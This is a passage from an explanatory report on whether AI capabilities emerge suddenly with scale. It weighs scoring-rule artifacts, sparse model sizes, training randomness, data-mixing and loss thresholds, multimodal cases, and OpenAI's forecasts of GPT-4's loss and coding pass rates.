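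In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether the decision was sound given the odds, ignoring the outcome, because a good bet can lose. Among models smaller than GPT-4, the larger ones had done worse on this task. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline for GPT-4, but it did better.

However, Hindsight Neglect isn't a typical task, because it came from a contest for problems with unusual trends. Both gains also came with roughly a tenfold increase in training compute or more, and developers seldom add that much from one model to the next.

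### How a scoring rule can make a smooth curve look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed a simpler explanation for such curves. A model may improve steadily on every token of its answers while the scoring method makes its score stay near zero and then rise sharply.

They begin with a scaling law like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, but without the floor. Let M be the number of parameters, k and r positive constants, and L the average loss on the tokens of the correct answer:

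L = (M/k)^(−r)

Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the right token:

p = e^(−L)

As the model grows, L shrinks toward zero and p rises smoothly toward 1. Suppose now that the answer is n tokens long and the tester gives a point only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

Probability of an exact match ≈ p^n = e^(−nL)

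The table shows the result for an answer of 20 tokens.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, the model's chance of getting each token right rises by about a quarter, while its chance of getting the whole answer right rises about 70-fold. The number of wrong tokens, however, falls in direct proportion to the error rate per token.

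Graphs of ability against model size usually put size on a logarithmic axis. Under a power law, each halving of the loss takes the same multiple of model size, so the halvings are evenly spaced along that axis. If the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the exact-match score for a 20-token answer rises from practically zero to 0.03%, 2%, 14% and 37%. The curve looks flat and then bends sharply, although nothing special happened to the model at the bend. The bend disappears if the score is also on a logarithmic axis.

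Schaeffer and colleagues admit that token errors are not actually independent, as they assume. One wrong token often leads to others, as when a mistake in carrying a digit spoils the rest of a sum. If errors cluster, whole answers are right more often than p^n predicts, and the curve is less steep. In the extreme case where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the exact-match score equals p and there is no distortion.

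GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much the length of an answer matters. If one treats each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% imply success rates per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. This calculation is rough, since some answers have four digits and a token can hold more than one digit. But the success rate per digit still more than doubles between the last two models, so with answers this short, measuring success per digit makes the rise less steep without removing it. Much of the remaining steepness may come from the 14-fold gap in compute.

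Multiple-choice questions can have a similar effect, even though their answers are short. Suppose a question has two options, and four successively larger models give the correct one a probability of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. If a model earns a point only when it gives the correct option the higher probability, the models score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score is more sensitive. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. The four models score 0.36, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24, which is a steady improvement with no jump at the last step.

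A test's overall score jumps when models begin to answer many of its questions correctly at about the same size, and rises gradually when those sizes vary widely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, contains a general version of this argument, in which a hidden score improves smoothly and the tester records only whether it has passed a threshold. If the hidden score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute, and the questions' thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the share of correct answers can rise from under 1% to over 99% within a single tenfold increase. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same increase raises the share only from about 40% to 60%.

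The number of questions on a test also matters. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.7 will produce a perfect 20-token answer about eight times in 10,000. On a test of 100 such questions, it has a 92% chance of scoring zero, and a reader may conclude that it lacks the ability. One of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei's team examined closely, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

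### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When answers of four or five digits were scored by exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and the improvement became gradual. On a much larger set of questions, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match. As their formula predicts, accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit.

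This is good evidence that the small models had some ability at arithmetic, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth. OpenAI offered only four sizes for outside use at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Four points can lie close to a smooth curve even if models of intermediate sizes would not.

For the second test, the researchers used BIG-bench, which has 39 preferred scoring rules. They measured how sharply results rose by comparing the whole range of a model family's scores with the typical step from one size to the next. By this measure, at most five of the 39 rules showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule that gives a point for preferring the correct option. That share would mean less if most of the tasks used one of these two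 rules anyway. The researchers made a more direct comparison with LaMDA, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps vanished when the researchers scored the same outputs by the Brier score.

They also warned that people who search through enough graphs will find some steep ones by luck. They counted at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 scoring rules and ten model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million. Those figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for some steep curves to appear by chance.

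In the third test, the researchers tried to produce sudden abilities in image models by changing the scoring rule. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such abilities in image models before. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. The results show that a scoring rule alone can produce an apparent jump in ability, but they are weak evidence about large multimodal models because these networks were tiny and could not handle text or sound.

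### Too few model sizes

A smooth change can also look like a sudden break when there are too few data points. Shah and colleagues, crediting Ruan and colleagues (2024), note that this can happen when five models span several orders of magnitude of compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan's team didn't train a new family of models but combined results from about 100 public ones, which fill many of the gaps between sizes. Using a method that can also be used for forecasting, they found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve.

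The 2022 graphs plotted few models. No Gopher model lies between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so MMLU scores could have risen steadily across that range without anyone seeing it. GPT-3's accuracy at addition could also have risen steadily between the model sizes tested. If accuracy follows an ordinary S-curve, a model midway in size between the two largest, on a logarithmic scale, would have scored about 37%, and the rise on the graph would have looked much less sudden.

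Missing model sizes make a rise look steeper than it is, but they don't create the flat stretch before it. LaMDA had 13 sizes, with only a fivefold gap in compute between the two largest, and its arithmetic scores still stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude before they rose. A strict scoring rule or a short test better explains such a flat stretch. Sparse data can also hide a real break, since a line through widely spaced points doesn't show what happens between them.

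### Whether partial credit removes the jumps

Wei and colleagues acknowledged, before their critics raised the point, that exact-match scoring can make small, accumulating improvements look like a sudden gain, but they called this at best an incomplete explanation. Five of their eight examples are classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer's team replied, in effect, that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold.

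For three BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes out an answer, Wei's team also compared exact match with rules that give partial credit, including BLEU. The jumps remained under every rule. This doesn't settle the dispute with the critics, because a rule can give partial credit without being proportional to the number of errors. BLEU scores matching runs of one to four words, multiplies the results together and takes a root, so an answer with no matching run of four can score zero even if most of its words are right. In simulations by Schaeffer's team, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another common partial-credit rule, both changed sharply when the error rate per token changed slightly. The result therefore shows that the jumps don't depend on exact match alone, but not whether they would remain under a rule that counts errors one by one.

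The 2022 paper's results on loss may be its most informative. Wei's team looked at six tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to gain an ability suddenly. On all six, the loss was already improving in the small models whose scores were flat, and the critics later made much the same observation. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss curve bent at about the model size where the score rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell for both right and wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. At a certain scale, the losses for right and wrong options diverged, and the scores rose. These changes in the loss curves suggest that something besides the scoring rule may have changed, but six tasks in one model family are a small sample.

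Wei's team also couldn't tell from a smooth loss curve where the score would rise. On multiple-choice questions, this is partly because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.35, while a wrong option goes from 0.25 to 0.40. Its loss has improved, but it now gives the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues cite later work by Schaeffer and others that found this effect in practice. Schaeffer's first paper describes progress under the better scoring rules as smooth, continuous and predictable, but progress can be smooth and continuous without being predictable.

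### When only a complete answer is useful

Even if the critics are right about the curves, the strict scoring rule may still measure what people care about. A program with one wrong token in 20 may not run, and neither may an attack on a computer system. To someone who needs working code, a model that goes from a 1% to an 82% chance of a complete answer has gained a new ability, even if its errors per token declined smoothly.

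Shah and colleagues doubt that the objection supports their own assumption of approximate continuity, because what a model can do in the world depends on whether its answers are useful, and answers often become useful only past some threshold. They also suspect hindsight bias, since researchers tend to pick a smooth measure after seeing a sudden gain on the natural one. For some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, no obvious smooth measure exists.

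The criticism that these measures depend on hindsight is only partly fair. Edit distance and the Brier score are old measures, and BIG-bench already used some measures that capture gradual improvement. A developer that knows the right answers to a test can record the probability each model assigns to them, starting with the first small model. The developer may not be able to predict from this when a model will become useful, but it can see improvement while the official score is still zero.

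That could be valuable, because attackers don't always need a model that usually succeeds. If a model gives a complete answer 1% of the time and someone can easily check each answer, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. Shah's team note that current models often find a correct answer to a hard problem when they get many tries. A strict score based on one attempt per question can therefore miss an ability that a patient user could already exploit. In such cases the ability seems to arrive later than it did, and a developer that relies on the score loses warning time.

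### What each side has established

Schaeffer's team have shown that common scoring rules can make gradual improvement look sudden, and that this explains much of the steepness in GPT-3's arithmetic and LaMDA's multiple-choice results. They could not test Gopher, Chinchilla or the original PaLM because those models were private, and those families produced several of the most striking curves. In their paper, they accept that large language models may have emergent abilities and conclude only that some earlier claims were probably mirages. Schaeffer was less cautious in the Stanford HAI news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he attributed the mirage entirely to "the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence, a view the paper supports.

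Wei's team established that models often score near chance on a task until they reach a certain size and well above chance beyond it, and that extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the change. This meets their definition of emergence, but it doesn't establish a jump, which requires the increase in inputs to be small. In each of their five model families, the largest model used between 5 and 66 times as much compute as the second largest. Most of their examples are therefore compatible with a gradual gain that went unobserved.

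Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers have used the word both for sudden jumps on a benchmark and for any skill that a developer didn't deliberately train. A model could acquire a skill of the second kind gradually, and the skill might still surprise people.

Other explanations imply that some jumps are real. Schaeffer's team discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that models learn language as many separate small skills. If a task needs several of these at once, performance may stay poor until the model has learned the last one. Another proposal is that the scaling law itself changes slope at certain points, which Schaeffer's team think could happen alongside the illusions they describe. Wei's team suggest that a problem with many steps might need a network with a minimum number of layers.

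*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends four checks for telling real breaks from apparent ones. An emergence claim is stronger if the effect survives a change of scoring rule, appears within separate groups of easy and hard questions, does not depend on one style of prompt, and occurs alongside an identifiable change inside the model. The 2022 evidence only partly meets these checks. Wei's team varied the scoring rule for a few tasks and split MMLU into four groups of subjects, all of which gave curves of similar shape. But grouping by subject does not separate easy questions from hard ones, and the team identified no internal mechanism.

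The check on prompts may be the most important of the four for these results. In the main examples, the models saw one or more solved examples before each question. A rising score might mean that larger models were better at working out a task from examples, and that smaller models already knew enough arithmetic or Persian. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that some researchers explain many supposedly emergent language skills this way. If they are right, one general improvement could have produced steep curves on many tests, and counting each test separately would exaggerate the number of surprises.

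Recent reviews treat the question as open. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which sharp gains persist under continuous measures, and it focuses more on what happens during training than on model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a similar finding by Du and colleagues, who propose defining emergent abilities by pre-training loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if it appears only in models with lower loss. On this definition, a small model trained for longer or on better data can gain the same ability as a large one, so a developer that watches only model size could fail to notice the ability.

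## Jumps that remain under better measures, in language and multimodal models

Scoring that gives partial credit removes many of the steep rises in ability that researchers reported in 2022, but some remain. Later experiments have found several possible causes, including random variation in training and competition for limited capacity inside the model. Nearly all of this work uses text, and most of it uses models far smaller than commercial ones.

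### Luck in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities by chance. Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the data. Both steps depend on the seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. Graphs of ability against size usually show only one run at each size, because large runs are expensive, so a reader can't tell how much of a steep rise is due to chance.

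In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on two artificial tasks, counting and addition, with 250 random seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. In the addition task, the models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were then tested on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few runs in between. A distribution with two peaks like this is called bimodal. Zhao and colleagues also use the word "multimodal", by which they mean having several peaks, not handling several kinds of data.

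Two groups of this kind are enough to produce steep curves. Suppose a run either learns a skill or doesn't, and the chance of learning it is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. A researcher who trains one model of each size will get one of these results:

| Result, from the smallest model to the largest | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 40.5% |
| Fail, succeed, succeed | 40.5% |
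| Succeed at every size | 4.5% |
| Fail at every size | 4.5% |
| Succeed at one size and fail at a larger one | 10% |

In 81% of cases, the researcher sees one clean switch from failure to success, although the average success rate over many runs rises evenly from 10% to 50% to 90%. Half of these switches come at the medium size and half at the large one, so two laboratories could use the same data and method and report that the ability emerges at different sizes. One researcher in ten would see a larger model apparently lose the skill.

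The example treats the three runs as independent, which is realistic even if the researcher uses the same seed each time. Zhao and colleagues point out that one seed gives unrelated starting numbers in networks of different sizes. In their counting experiment, one seed produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line. They chose these two as the most extreme of the 250, so the pair doesn't show how often chance produces such a large difference.

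On addition, the most common score among runs jumped from low to high at a certain network size. The share of runs that solved more than 20% of the long sums, and the average score of those runs, mostly rose gradually. But highly successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the network reached three layers. Adding a third layer to a two-layer network increases its size by only about half, so this comes close to a jump in the strict sense, though in a toy model. Single-layer networks failed however wide they were. The skill seems to need a minimum capacity, well below the size at which most runs learn it.

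The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure (the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer), so the scoring rule doesn't explain them.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started from two already trained Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained each model 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. All 80 runs of the larger model scored around 25% or better. The distribution of loss on the test answers across runs also had separate peaks, while that of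 the general training loss had only one.

However, guessing earns 25% on MMLU. The runs that scored near zero had not learned to answer with one of the listed options, so the split reflected differences in answer format much more than differences in knowledge of law or medicine.

A third experiment shows that more capacity can make some training runs turn out worse. Small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a cruder rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the cruder rule and scored 0%.

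These results are a problem for a developer who relies on tests of smaller models. If a small model has a 10% chance of acquiring a dangerous skill, the developer would need 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it, and nobody trains large models that many times. It is unclear how much large models trained from scratch vary from run to run. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs varied far less than the 0.5-billion-parameter ones, which suggests that chance matters less once a model is comfortably large enough for a task. But a new model will always be near the size threshold for some skills.

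### Competition for room inside a model

A jump can also come from how a model divides its limited capacity among the things it could learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented 320,000 people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because these facts were random, a model couldn't work them out and had to memorise them. The researchers wrote the facts up as short biographies, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture.

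The smaller models remembered almost nothing, but above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%. The model sizes span a factor of about 30, and the rise takes up only part of that range. Gu and colleagues scored answers by exact match, but the loss on held-out data shows the same kind of break.

Their explanation is that the model behaves like someone packing a bag of fixed size, who takes whatever is worth most for the room it occupies. In simplified form, let M be the model's capacity and r the share of biographies in the data. Suppose that the loss on web text is A × M^(−α) + C, where A, α and C are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by about αA × M^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows. Spending the unit on biographies lowers the loss on biographies by a fixed amount v, because every invented fact is equally common. Biographies become worth learning when:

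r × v > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

In a small model, the right-hand side is larger, and all the capacity goes to web text. As M grows, the right-hand side falls until the inequality holds, and extra capacity then goes to biographies until the model has stored them all. A smooth scaling law for web text thus leads the model to start learning another kind of knowledge suddenly. If α is 0.3 and r is small, doubling the capacity cuts the share of biographies needed for this to start by a factor of about 2.5.

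Repetition barely helped models below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer than usual on data that was 20% biographies. It was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorised almost none. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the biographies with examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the pattern isn't limited to memorised facts.

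This is some of the clearest evidence for a jump with model size, and the jump was predictable. The critical share of special data follows a power law in model size, which Gu and colleagues confirmed with facts from Wikipedia. Researchers who knew this law could forecast the jump. If they looked only at the scores of small models, they would conclude that those models had learned nothing from the biographies, a mistake that would matter more if the data were about dangerous pathogens.

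Real training data may seldom produce such a sharp jump. The invented facts all occur equally often, while facts in ordinary text range from very common to very rare. If each fact becomes worth learning at a different model size, total knowledge will rise gradually even though each fact appears suddenly.

### Loss thresholds

Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, used less compute than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but outperformed it on MMLU because it trained on more and better data. Since model size can be a misleading measure of ability, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their pre-training loss.

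Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested each of them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in both languages), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and less training, fitted the same curves, and none of them clearly beat chance on those four tests.

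Du and colleagues summarise the pattern with a threshold η:

Score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pre-training loss, and f(L) grows as L falls. The MMLU score stayed near 25% until the loss fell below the threshold, then climbed gradually. The slope of the curve changes at the threshold but the score does not jump, so this result does not by itself meet the definition of a jump.

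A kink can be gentle when plotted against compute. In the invented scaling law used earlier, which has a loss floor of 1.70, the loss reaches 2.20 after a millionfold increase in compute, and the next tenfold increase lowers it only to about 2.15. Unless f rises very steeply, that small fall won't take a model from guessing to mastery.

The kink remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but because the models became less confident, not because they knew more. With four options, it adds up the squared errors in all four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without knowing a single answer. Before the threshold,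 the models in this experiment never did better than 0.75. Some of the smooth progress that critics of emergence found in LaMDA's Brier scores may have had the same cause, since larger LaMDA models at first also gave fewer extreme probabilities.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a later test in which models with nearly equal loss had different abilities. Elhady and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained mostly on English, and trained it further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version on only the new language and another on a mix that included 20% English. The two reached almost the same perplexity in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version trained with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and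 4,000, while the other version's score never rose sharply. The model trained without English soon lost most of its ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt.

Berti and colleagues think this directly contradicts the idea that equal loss brings equal ability. But Du's team made that claim only for models with the same data, tokens and architecture, and Elhady's two versions had different data, so the result limits the claim without refuting it. This matters in practice because developers change their data from one model to the next, and a loss threshold of 2.2 on one collection of text has no fixed equivalent on another.

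It is unclear why four such different tests share a threshold. Du's team suggests that these four are simply harder than the other eight. Berti and colleagues suspect that a deeper change inside the model affects both loss and ability. One candidate they describe is a mechanism that Yang and colleagues found by examining how models solve abstract puzzles. Some parts of the network turn words into variables, others continue the pattern among the variables, and others turn the result back into words. Models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, had this mechanism, but four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion, lacked a robust version of it. GPT-2 is also older and was trained on far less data, so its size may not be the reason.

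Sharp breaks are hard to find in large collections of models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and saw no sudden transition on any of the 12. Scores changed gradually with size and sometimes fell. But models from different developers would cross the same threshold at different sizes, so combining them could make many sudden jumps look like one gradual change. The statistical method also fits smooth curves by design. The study is good evidence against a universal size at which abilities appear suddenly, but weaker evidence against sudden jumps within a single model family.

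### Abrupt changes during training

Some researchers plot ability against training time instead of model size. A sudden rise on such a graph means that one model improved abruptly as it saw more data. It doesn't mean that ability jumps between a fully trained model and a larger one, because the smaller model might acquire the same skill at a similar point in its training.

The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks first memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new sums. Long afterwards, they suddenly began to solve the new sums too.

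Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a similar change in ordinary language in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, one character at a time, and repeated the run with five seeds. Early on, the model wrote mostly single letters and fragments such as "th" and "yo". Around epoch 250 of 600 (an epoch is normally one pass through the data), the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and "you" replaced "y" and "yo". The loss fell smoothly throughout training.

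They also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. For rare, random events the ratio is close to 1. For correct words it fell below 1, and for incorrect words it rose towards 1, which Hong and Hong interpret as a sign of hidden order. There is a simpler explanation. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then:

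Variance / mean = 21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p

For incorrect words, the ratio is p. More correct spelling alone would therefore move both ratios in the reported direction. The changes in spelling and word length are better evidence, but the transition was not instantaneous, because the number of different correct words kept growing quickly until about epoch 400.

A change like this may not carry over to large models. Most large models don't read letter by letter, so they don't have to learn that "y", "o" and "u" form a word. They also see most of their data only once or a few times, while this model reread one short text hundreds of times. A tiny model has few skills to learn, so one change can alter almost everything it writes, but in a large model it would affect one skill among many.

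### Multimodal models

Far fewer studies have looked for jumps in models that handle images or video than in text models. Researchers have sorted hundreds of text tasks and compared thousands of models, but the multimodal evidence comes from a handful of experiments. Several of these follow a model through training, so they provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Berti and colleagues' survey covers multimodal models only where the results help to explain text models.

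The most systematic results concern loss. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most of them on text and images together from the start. They varied model size, from 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters, and the amount of data, and therefore compute, so their results show how loss changes with scale. Loss followed a power law with nearly the same exponent as in GPT-3, which was trained on text alone.

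| Held-out data | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | −0.061 | 13% |
| Web pages that mix text and images | −0.046 | 10% |
| Text only | −0.042 | 9% |
| Average of the three | −0.049 | 11% |
| GPT-3, text only | −0.048 | 10% |

The exponent also changed little when Shukor and colleagues altered the proportions of the three kinds of data. Adding images doesn't seem to make the loss less regular. But as with text models, a regular loss curve can't rule out jumps in individual skills. These models write only text, and a model that produces pictures might behave differently.

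**Reading text in images** is the clearest case of a multimodal skill that appears suddenly. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (Park, Chun and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a caption but don't generate text. The test used 3,000 pictures, each showing a written sentence such as "Person standing in the library by the books". For each picture, the model had to pick the matching sentence from a set of captions. If the set contained all 3,000 sentences, guessing would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

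The horizontal axis is the number of picture-caption pairs the model has seen. The model got better at recognising objects in photographs from the beginning. Its ability to read stayed near zero until about 200 million pairs, then rose quickly, eventually to more than 70%. The rise came at about the same point in runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion pairs, although pictures with readable captions were probably common in the data from the start. Park and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards the general meaning of a picture first and the details of letters later.

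All three runs passed 200 million pairs, so all three finished models could read, and a comparison of only the finished models would have missed the jump. A larger version of the model learned in the same order and read better, but two sizes are too few to show whether reading appears suddenly as models grow.

Park and colleagues also plotted reading against object recognition for 114 public CLIP models. Models with less than about 40% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could hardly read, but many above that level could read. This resembles the loss thresholds of Du's team, because the horizontal axis measures how much a model has learned rather than its size.

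The scoring rule may make the rise look steeper than it was. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right sentence first, so moving that sentence from 1,500th place to second does not change the score. The average rank of the right sentence would have been a better test of suddenness. The new skill was also narrower than the word "reading" suggests. When the model had to match a written sentence with a photograph of the scene it describes, the smaller version succeeded only about 10% of the time after training on a billion pairs, and this ability grew slowly. The model may have been matching the shapes of words more than understanding them.

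Park and colleagues mention an earlier finding that larger CLIP models treat a red circle drawn on a picture as a cue to focus on that region, while smaller ones don't. The models learn this from web pictures that contain such circles and have matching captions. The example is useful because nobody set out to teach the skill, but a difference between small and large models doesn't show how abruptly it appears at sizes in between.

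**Image editing** is the main example in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), a study of BAGEL, a model that both interprets and produces pictures. The paper calls an ability emerging if it is absent early in pre-training and present later, so it plots scores against the number of training tokens within a single run. Different abilities came close to their best scores at very different points in the run.

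| Ability | Training tokens needed to reach 85% of the best score |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | 0.18 trillion |
| Producing images from text | 0.68 trillion |
| Simple editing of images | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

The order makes sense, because editing a picture requires both understanding it and drawing. But simple editing took almost four times as many training tokens as producing images, so it must have required more than the two separate skills. BAGEL began with a trained language model and a trained image encoder, which helps explain why it could answer questions about images so early.

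The table shows how late each ability developed, which doesn't establish that it developed suddenly. A score that rose in a straight line from zero over the 5.1 trillion tokens of the two main training stages would reach 85% of its final value at about 4.3 trillion, later than any ability in the table. Stronger evidence of a jump is that the score for editing with reasoning, which includes requests such as turning an object into a design sketch, rose from 15 to 45 out of 100 late in training. Another model graded each of the 350 answers as 0, 1 or 2, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise.

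A change in training might explain the late gain, though. At about the time the score began to climb, the developers raised the image resolution and increased the share of data that mixes text with sequences of images from 25% to 45%. They argue that resolution wasn't the cause, because performance on simple editing hardly changed when it increased. That doesn't rule out the added data, which they included specifically to teach reasoning across text and images. The gain may therefore have come from the change in data, and testing this would require a training run with a constant data mixture.

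Video generators can do some tasks that nobody trained them for. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that Google's Veo 3 can outline objects, detect edges, simulate tool use and solve mazes, and they call these untrained abilities emergent. Showing that one model can solve a maze doesn't establish whether the skill arrived suddenly, because it doesn't track how performance changes with, for example, model size or training. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes similar work in which video generators marked out anatomical structures in CT scans and predicted later scans, but notes that researchers have rarely explored reasoning in such models.

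## How well gains can be predicted before and after training

A developer that could forecast a model's abilities would have time to prepare for them, even if some arrived abruptly. A model's loss is the easiest to forecast, followed by its average score across many tasks and then its score on a single task. Dangerous abilities are the hardest, because there may be no good test for them and smaller models may show no sign of them. Forecasts made before training also tend to leave out gains that come later from better prompts, tools and software.

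### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the loss of two language models to within 0.7% from runs that used 300 times less compute. The method has also worked in particle physics, where *Predict before you train* (2026) reports errors below 0.7% for five models, the largest of which used 113 times the compute of any model in the fit.

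An error of 0.7% is larger than it sounds, because loss changes slowly as compute increases. In the invented model used earlier, the loss is 2.41 at 1,000 units of compute and falls by about 0.08 with the next tenfold increase. An error of 0.7% is about 0.017, a fifth of that fall, which is like misjudging the compute by a factor of 1.6. A prediction with that error is accurate enough for planning a training run, but it is little help in predicting what the trained model will be able to do.

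To forecast something closer to an ability, OpenAI used HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that this formula held approximately:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E means the average over a group of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to smaller models. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and the minus sign makes the average positive. As compute grows, this average shrinks towards 0 and the pass rate rises towards 1. The table shows an invented case in which α is 1, k is 0.2 and the largest model's compute is 1.

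| Training compute | Average of −log(pass rate) | Typical pass rate (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.98 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.51 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% |

The values in the middle column form a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can forecast the 37% by extending the line from models with 0.001 units of compute or less.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates in this way from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before training finished. Its published chart covers the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

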